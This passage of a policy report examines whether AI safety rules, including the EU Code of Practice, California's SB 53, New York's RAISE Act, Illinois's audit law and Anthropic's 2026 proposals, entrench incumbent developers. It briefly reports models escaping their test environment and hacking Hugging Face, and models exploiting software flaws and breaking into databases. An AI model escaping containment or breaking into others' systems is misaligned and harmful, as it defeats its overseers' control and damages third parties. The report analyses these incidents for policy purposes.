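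Two European challengers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, sought exemptions for the models on which other companies build their products, as the theory of fixed costs predicts smaller firms will. They preferred rules on how people use AI, and in late 2023 the French and German governments adopted much of their argument. They did not get a full exemption, but the final Act reserved the costly testing duties for models above the threshold, which few models had exceeded. Both the incumbent and the challengers had asked for less regulation, and the sharpest disagreement was between developers and the lawmakers who wanted binding rules for them.

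Most large developers signed the Code in 2025. AI for Less Suffering's copy of the Commission's list of signatories includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the smaller developer Cohere. Musk's xAI, a newcomer, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers testing, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers feared the testing rules most.

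Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance by another route. Its refusal, like its opposition to SB 1047, shows that incumbents do not all have the same interests. Mistral's signature shows that a challenger can oppose a law and later decide that following an agreed code is the simplest way to comply with it.

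There is no well-known case of an incumbent pressing the EU for stricter evaluations than officials had proposed. This is only modest evidence against the moat accusation, because companies commented on several drafts of the Code, often on technical points, and a request for a particular testing method could have escaped public notice. A company that wanted a higher standard could also have kept quiet and relied on the state of the art clause to raise it.

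Campaigners have made the clearest calls for strict enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked for full enforcement, including fines and the removal of models from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own claims, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims. They also argued that enforcement would benefit European companies. If so, strict testing would commercially benefit some rivals of the American incumbents.

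Enforcement is too recent to show how it affects challengers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. The most visible pressure so far has fallen on two incumbents. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response.

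## State laws after SB 1047 in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois let each large developer choose its own tests and then require it to do what it promised, whereas the European Union requires developers to use state-of-the-art tests. California passed SB 53 in 2025. New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. All three laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they are unlikely to create a moat. SB 53 still led to the best-known accusation of regulatory capture since the licensing debate.

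### What the laws require

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model appears to fall outside both tiers unless it uses that much computation itself.

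A large developer has four main duties:

1. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators.
2. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results.
3. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
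4. It must report critical safety incidents.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but its release report needs to include little more than contact details, a date and a description of the model's languages and intended uses.

None of the three laws specifies a test that a model must take or pass. But a large developer must follow its own framework, so any capability evaluation it promises there becomes a legal duty. Developers therefore partly choose their own burden, which gives them a reason to promise less. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement could give incumbents' practices some influence over other developers, as in Europe, but a company only has to explain its approach to those practices, not match them.

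New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table combines the texts published by the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with two lawyers' guides, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026):

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
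|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
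| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. The texts mostly support the second view, because a developer can use nearly the same framework in all three states. Developers could hardly leave these states anyway, since together they make up about 40 percent of the American AI market by Illinois lawmakers' estimate (Dougherty, 2026).

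### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside review. A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer complied and assesses its internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

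*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditor checks a company against its own published standards. This is easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities, so more firms should be able to do it, though the law still requires them to have experience with experts in frontier safety. The auditor also has no power to stop a release.

The cost should be modest for a company of this size. A month of outside review, including the developer's own staff time, costs about €92,000 by The Future Society's figures. Even an audit ten times as expensive would cost only about 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue.

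The law also requires large developers to pay the state's costs of administering it, each according to its "pro rata share". If officials divided these costs equally, each developer's share would be a fixed compliance cost. Suppose administration cost $4 million a year and eight developers shared it. Each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.0025 percent for one with $20 billion. Dividing the costs in proportion to revenue would remove even this small difference.

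### How the bills became lighter

Legislators weakened SB 53 in September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped the audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will suggest new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

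RAISE changed in a similar way. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required a yearly audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The California committee's comparison lists the bill's penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the audit, lowered the penalties and adopted California's thresholds.

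A clause deleted from RAISE could have mattered more to challengers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier version of the bill that covered "distilled" models costing at least $5 million in computing. A distilled model is a small one that learns from a larger model's output. The clause was probably a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model performed nearly as well as the leaders. The full testing programme, priced earlier at $3.5 million, would have added 70 percent to the cost of a $5 million model. But the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would have burdened the cheap models of a challenger above that threshold but not a start-up that had trained only cheap models.

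Much of the pressure came from industry. The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto RAISE, according to Kiowa County Press. The bill's sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. The sponsors had an obvious reason to stress this, but CSIS similarly concludes that legislators in both states added audit requirements and then removed them amid industry opposition. If regulatory capture shaped these laws, it did so mostly by weakening them.

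Critics of California's SB 53 also made a request that more closely resembles moat-building. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations CCIA and TechNet complained that the bill focused on "large developers" and left out small ones whose models might be just as dangerous. Under the economic argument set out earlier, covered companies that want a moat should ask for rules that cover small developers too. However, the groups had a respectable safety argument. They cited DeepSeek, and the experts Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 also advised against thresholds based on company size. The groups may also have raised the objection mainly to slow the bill down.

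### What the $500 million line does to the moat argument

The revenue threshold prevents most of the direct moat effect, because it spares the companies that a fixed cost might push out of the market. Incumbents pay for frameworks, risk summaries and audits, while their smallest competitors pay for almost none of them.

A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold could afford to comply. Rinehart's highest estimate of the first-year cost of an early version of RAISE is $283,000, excluding audits and computing, which is less than 0.06 percent of that revenue. Running the full testing programme for three major models a year, which no state requires, would cost $10.5 million, or 2.1 percent. A developer is unlikely to hold down its sales to avoid these costs, though a challenger might do so under a more expensive rule.

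Mistral and Cohere are among the challengers closest to the revenue threshold. Mistral's chief executive said in February 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million, while Cohere reported about $240 million for 2025. Both would have been above California's original threshold of $100 million, so when legislators raised it in September, they spared the sort of mid-sized rival that an incumbent might have wanted to burden. Mistral could cross the higher threshold soon if it keeps growing, but it would still have no duties under these laws until it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

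Counting revenue rather than wealth also has odd results. Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so it could train an enormous model and stay in the lighter tier. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation doesn't get this relief, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

It is harder to say which developers pass the computation threshold. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that California's full duties would in practice reach only those two companies. That is probably too few, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, which also makes coverage hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic described SB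 53 as covering "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the companies bound by the Illinois law. A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices facing California.

The remaining worry is that lawmakers will lower the thresholds. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". A new office in New York can already add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. Later amendments are therefore worth watching, but SB 53 would not burden start-ups unless the legislature passed another act, so supporting the bill would not have been enough for a company that wanted to burden them.

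### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large developer to endorse SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, which the California committee reproduces, it argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. It wrote that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work to compete. It also praised the bill for exempting smaller companies.

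On 13 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that people were right to be afraid of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

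Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 21 October. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic would have preferred one national standard, but had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress had not passed anything to replace them.

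Sacks's claim about start-ups is the weakest part of the charge. When he made it, SB 53 would not take effect for more than two months, and it would exempt nearly every start-up. In June 2025 Anthropic's Clark, whose essay later provoked Sacks, had also criticised the RAISE bill as too broad and warned that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic would have had little reason to object if it were trying to burden small competitors.

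Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in the wave of state laws. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, which drew on the report by Newsom's experts, and the state Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Built In reports that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Those laws covered many subjects, most of which had little to do with catastrophic risk.

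Amodei's reply is also incomplete. Anthropic's customers include thousands of start-ups, but these build on its models. A start-up that trains a competing model is a rival, and harming it could make commercial sense for Anthropic. The exemption is a better answer to this concern than the customer list, but Anthropic had proposed a narrower exemption than the one that passed. In July 2025 it suggested a threshold of around $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in yearly research and capital spending, so the rules would have covered companies of Mistral's size if they trained a large enough model.

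The letter also fits the milder commercial motive of wanting the law to require what a company already does. But the competitors that would have to match Anthropic are other large developers, and Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. The law could raise their costs by only a trivial amount compared with their budgets, which would not drive any of them out of the market.

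The warnings about AI risk have held up better than the accusation that they were fear-mongering. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, including cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases. A company can profit from a warning that proves correct, but it can't fairly be accused of inventing the danger.

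The movement of people between companies and policy work is a stronger reason for concern, though it involves more than one company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 and helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the same report, now works at OpenAI. Another of the report's writers moved to the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Such moves are normal in a small field, and none of them shows that anyone acted improperly. But they give the largest companies familiar contacts among the people who interpret the law, an advantage that Dickinson's account of capture predicts and that a revenue threshold does not remove.

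### Election money

By then both sides were preparing to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate groups for state elections and promised them tens of millions of dollars.

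Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. The gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had reported for 2025.

Each side presented itself as protecting small companies. Leading the Future argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and help China, and Andreessen Horowitz had long said that such laws hurt "Little Tech" most. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, explains that President Trump made the same point about start-ups in his order against state AI laws. Anthropic replied that good rules would mean more scrutiny for companies like itself, and continued to cite the exemption for small ones.

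The patchwork argument has some force against the 100 or more other state laws, many of which apply to ordinary businesses that use AI. It has very little force against these three, because a start-up that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no obligations under them.

The sums are also far larger than the cost of complying. Anthropic's $20 million would pay for the full testing programme more than five times over, and the $125 million would pay for it about 36 times. Both sides were probably trying to influence future laws, including whether Congress would override the states, since the paperwork in SB 53 cannot have been the main reason for spending this much. The spending is therefore better evidence of what each side fears or hopes for next than of who gains from the present rules.

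### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI also opposed SB 53, though less strongly than it had opposed SB 1047. It isn't on the California committee's list of opponents, which consists of trade associations. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the EU's Code of Practice or worked with the federal government's testing body. The final law granted a small part of this request by letting officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

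In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

The gap lies in how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can count, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers does not by itself meet any of these conditions. Legislators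 limited some of the categories to actual harm when they narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another party's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law.

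OpenAI's strategy is hard to infer from its positions. It asked for licences in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, resisted SB 53 in 2025 and asked for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026. At least three explanations fit the August request, though none would have predicted it in July. Under the moat theory, OpenAI could have changed its mind once it had paid for monitoring that its rivals lacked. It may instead have wanted to repair its reputation, or to get a narrow rule before legislators wrote a broad one. Or it may simply have learned from a frightening failure.

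The change may have begun before the incident. Particle News, an aggregator of other outlets' reports, lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the Illinois bill, which became law about three weeks before the escape. If that is right, OpenAI had already accepted yearly audits, which industry opposition had removed in California and New York.

The details of an amendment would be more informative than OpenAI's reasons for wanting one. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not ask to lower the computation or revenue threshold. If legislators required monitoring only of large developers, challengers would gain a slight cost advantage. If they required it of every frontier developer, SB 53 would for the first time make a company with little revenue pay for continuous safety work.

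### The first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and no prominent developer has publicly blamed it for a closure, a cancelled model or a departure from California. This is weak evidence, because the companies most likely to suffer are exempt and a start-up that never forms makes no announcement. Still, it is what one would expect, because developers can meet the law's release requirements with the model documentation they already publish, and three companies' escaped models did not trigger the law.

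Better figures on the burden may be slow to come. California's first yearly reports are due by January 2027, but they will cover safety incidents, employees' complaints and possible new definitions, not what companies spent. New York's law will have just taken effect by then. The first real measure of cost will probably be the price of the Illinois audits in 2028, when a company newly above $500 million will have to hire an auditor in the same market as OpenAI and Google.

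## The 2026 calls for mandatory testing and outside auditors

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the United States to make safety testing compulsory for the largest AI developers, with outside evaluators and a legal way to stop a dangerous release. By the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted officials to be able to halt a company's training run. This is the clearest case of an incumbent asking for demanding tests since OpenAI and Microsoft called for licences in 2023. It is also easier to judge, because Anthropic published thresholds and a list of duties, and its draft federal law leaked in October.

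### Anthropic's June framework

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had until then backed laws requiring only transparency. He argued that nobody had known which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously leading models could threaten computer security, had settled the matter. He compared AI models to aeroplanes and wanted oversight like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. President Trump's 2 June order provided only for voluntary review of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to go further and make testing mandatory.

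The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover a developer only if it met two conditions. It must develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered developer would have five main duties:

1. It tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
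2. It publishes a safety framework and follows it, issues a risk report at least every six months, and describes major new models in a "system card", a document on their abilities, tests and safeguards.
3. Within six months of the law's enactment, it starts regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator reads the unredacted risk report, examines the developer's most capable models and publishes a review.
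4. It protects its models and training systems against theft, including theft by employees.
5. It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Anthropic was less definite about who could evaluate models and how the government should block one. It suggested "exploring" a licensing system for evaluators and paying them from public money or a common industry fund. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. An agency could act if a developer's documents were missing, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its remedies would include fines and a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court first.

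The evaluator in OpenAI's 2026 plan for binding tests could not block a release, so the plan gives nobody the power to shut a challenger out of the market. Some of Anthropic's options do grant that power.

### From testing releases to pacing development

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond testing and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the models that escaped from OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

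1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other leading companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

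Like SB 53, the first step would legally require what Anthropic already does, but only of peers that could easily afford it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He had considered two ways to pace development, and now preferred a hold on models that become dangerously capable without matching safeguards over a cap on the computing used for research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, explains that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, and calls the result something close to "a license to train".

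How such a licence affected competition would depend heavily on how developers got past a hold. Suppose a challenger is 12 months behind the leader, and the leader needs nine months to satisfy the regulator after reaching the capability threshold. The challenger then reaches the threshold three months after the leader passes. If it can copy the leader's published safeguards and pass in three months, the gap shrinks from 12 months to six, but if it has to develop its own and needs 15 months, the gap grows to 18.

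Amodei expects something like the first outcome because, he argues, other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them. That is plausible for a testing method or a training technique, but less plausible for a large security department, which each company has to build for itself.

Hours after the November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. They did not name a regulator or a means of enforcement.

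### The stock offering and the question of who decides

One critic, Karpf (2026), wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when these proposals appeared, Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He welcomed regulation and accepted for the sake of argument that Amodei's worry was genuine, but did not think the industry should police itself. Karpf's question about who should set the pace is more pressing because Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

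The timing is weaker evidence of motive than it first appears. Investors would pay more for a company with a protected lead, but less for one whose products the government might hold back. The essays also followed a summer of serious incidents, so the coming stock offering and the growing danger could each explain a September essay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Associated Press reported, and Amodei asked for stronger rules in a letter 11 days later. If he had wanted only to impress buyers of the offering, he could have stopped once trading began. Analysts at Wedbush, an investment firm, expected the letter to have no material effect on Anthropic's near-term revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

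David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability to discipline developers instead of an approval system. His challenge is fair, because a company convinced of the danger can delay its own models today. But it doesn't address the risk that a company that slows down alone will lose customers to one that doesn't. Liability also affects competitors unequally, as the dispute over SB 1047 showed.

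### Amodei's reply to Gavin Baker

Amodei gave the fullest defence against the moat accusation in August, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. Baker had written that people in Silicon Valley found a rumour about Anthropic believable because it fit Amodei's public messaging. Amodei called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He added that AI concentrates power anyway, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing.

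Amodei then wrote that the laws Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies, and that the tests it had recommended to the White House and to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, were stricter for the most advanced models. He added that pacing, at least in the form Anthropic preferred, would restrain the leading developers but not those catching up. He concluded that all of this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

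The first claim is mostly right. Amodei exaggerated when he said that California's SB 53 fully exempts companies below its $500 million threshold, because those that train large enough models still have to report incidents. He also said that Anthropic had objected to a lower threshold in SB 1047, but that threshold was based on training costs. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million. The threshold in its 2026 framework is five times higher, so the company has moved in the direction he described on this point.

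The framework's wording gives less support to the second claim. It has no lighter tests for covered models that lag behind the leaders. A developer must publish a system card when a new model is materially more capable than its own earlier models in any of the four areas of danger. A challenger's first covered model would therefore need a card even if five competitors already sold something stronger. An incumbent could release a cheaper version of last year's product without one, provided it kept comparable safeguards. The European Code of Practice similarly favours companies with a record. Anthropic does say that regulators should hold models of equal capability to the same standard, which would stop officials from favouring a familiar name but would not lighten the requirements for a latecomer. Amodei was describing advice to the administration, so the tests he recommended there may have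 had the tiers that the framework lacks.

His third claim seems to conflict with the September essay, which promised leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no leader would fall behind another. If he meant that the leaders would keep their advantage over everyone else, that would contradict his August statement that pacing would also help challengers.

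### Whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier

On 17 October Sacks wrote that the leaked draft of Anthropic's bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, when, according to EconoTimes, he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

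Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is now a low threshold. By Epoch AI's count in May 2026, lowering the threshold from the state laws' 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the number of models covered from three to roughly eighteen. On the earlier assumptions about computing prices, a training run of 10^25 operations now costs about $15 million, which many start-ups could afford.

But the framework also sets a condition on revenue and spending, so a start-up with $50 million in sales and a $100 million research budget would remain exempt whatever it trained. An Anthropic spokesperson said in October that the draft bill represented the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps this condition, Sacks's claim about start-ups is wrong for the same reason as his claim about SB 53. He would be right if lawmakers dropped the condition and kept the computing threshold, the amendment challengers have most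 reason to fear.

A better version of his argument concerns established software companies. The framework counts "AI-derived" revenue without defining the term. A company might sell $2 billion of accounting software a year, add an assistant to every product and train its own model for $15 million. It might be far below the $500 million threshold if officials counted only what customers pay for the assistant, but it would be far above if they counted sales of every product that contains AI, as would many firms that nobody regards as AI developers. The threshold rises with inflation, but sales of AI are growing much faster than prices, so it will cover more of the industry over time.

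The framework also allows for replacing the computing threshold with one based on capabilities, which Anthropic says may make sense because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. It proposes that a government agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with input from industry and others. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The new proposal has no such protection. A capability threshold would close an obvious safety gap, since a cheap model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. Whether it would burden small companies depends on whether the condition on revenue and spending was kept.

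### A developer just above the line

A company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford the testing and outside review. Three full testing programmes a year would cost $10.5 million at the earlier estimate. Adding two outside reviews at about $1 million each, a generous estimate, and five embedded evaluators on San Francisco salaries would bring the total to just under $15 million. That is 3 percent of the company's revenue, but less than 0.1 percent for an incumbent with $20 billion. Security is a separate expense and could cost more than all the tests, because the framework bases it on the consequences of a theft, not the size of the company.

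These costs would inconvenience a challenger of that size but not drive it out of the market, so the framework is a poor moat as far as fixed costs are concerned.

The rule on evaluators poses the greater danger. Every covered developer would need a qualified evaluator within six months, and there are already too few. Under one of Anthropic's enforcement options, the agency could bar a developer from releasing more covered models because it had not completed an independent evaluation, or because its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. The agency would not need to find that the model was dangerous. The European Code lets a developer proceed if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, but the framework has no such exception.

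A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research spends about $77 million every four weeks, which is 22 times the price of the full testing programme. If evaluators served the largest developers first, waiting a few months could hurt a challenger more than paying for every test in the framework. Incumbents could also be delayed, but they have more products to sell while they wait.

Anthropic's own suggestions could remove most of this advantage. Random assignment would put the challenger and the incumbent in the same position, pooled funding would stop a rich company from outbidding others, and a government evaluator could serve any developer that still had none. But the framework requires an evaluator within six months, while it leaves these measures as options for lawmakers to consider. It would be easy to add a clause excusing a developer that had searched for an evaluator in good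 faith.

### An agreement to slow down

The second step of Amodei's September plan raises a different competition problem, because antitrust law can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a cartel, even if they mean well. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In practice, that support would have to be an antitrust exemption or official approval with the same effect.

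The earlier three-developer example shows why it matters who joins such an agreement. Each developer there earned $225 million before fixed costs of $200 million. If two of them agree to restrict sales and act as a single seller, the market works as though it had two firms, each earning $400 million before fixed costs. The partners split their $400 million, so each only covers its fixed costs and loses its entire $25 million profit. The outsider keeps its full $400 million, and its profit rises to $200 million. If all three join, they share a monopolist's $900 million, and each earns $300 million before fixed costs.

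A pacing agreement that did not bind challengers, which Amodei said Anthropic preferred, would tend to help the challengers. An agreement that also covered them would be profitable for every company in it and bad for customers. Anyone drafting an exemption should therefore first check whether challengers must obey the limits.

The example concerns how much developers sell, whereas pacing would limit how fast they improve their models. If slower improvement saved each of the two partners more than $25 million in research, both would gain even with the outsider free to compete. Leading developers spend billions, so savings on that scale are plausible. The companies could then profit from an exemption without excluding anyone, because their customers would wait longer for better models. That possibility gives Altman and Musk a commercial reason to like the plan, though fear of an accident is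 another reason.

Amodei's November version needs less of an antitrust exemption. If a qualified agency decides which models to hold back, the companies are obeying a law and don't need to agree among themselves. OpenAI's essay of the same day proposes shared limits without a regulator, which is closer to the kind of arrangement that antitrust law exists to prevent.

### Voluntary audits and the customers who may demand them

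The federal government had so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed one set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

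These requirements cover only six enormous companies, not their challengers, and each of the six can easily afford an auditor. But the companies must choose auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first audits may help define what counts as an audit. All six will also be hiring at the same time from a small pool of specialists.

A voluntary norm can also spread through purchasing. If a federal agency or a bank began asking every AI supplier for an outside audit, it would in effect extend the Accord to companies that never signed it. A statute can exempt developers below $500 million in revenue, but a purchasing contract would exempt small suppliers only if the customer included an exemption. An audit costing $1 million would take 20 percent of the revenue of a challenger that sold $5 million a year to the government, but 0.2 percent for an incumbent that sold $500 million, so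 some challengers would stop bidding.

This is a prediction, but it has a partial precedent in websites' preference for large vendors when GDPR enforcement began. Buyers could avoid the problem by accepting a cheaper review from small suppliers, or by asking for audits only of models above a certain capability level. Amodei has argued that rules should be strictest for the leading developers, so Anthropic would probably support either approach.

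### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the bill's central provision would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

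Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It was also weaker than Anthropic's own framework in several places:

| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
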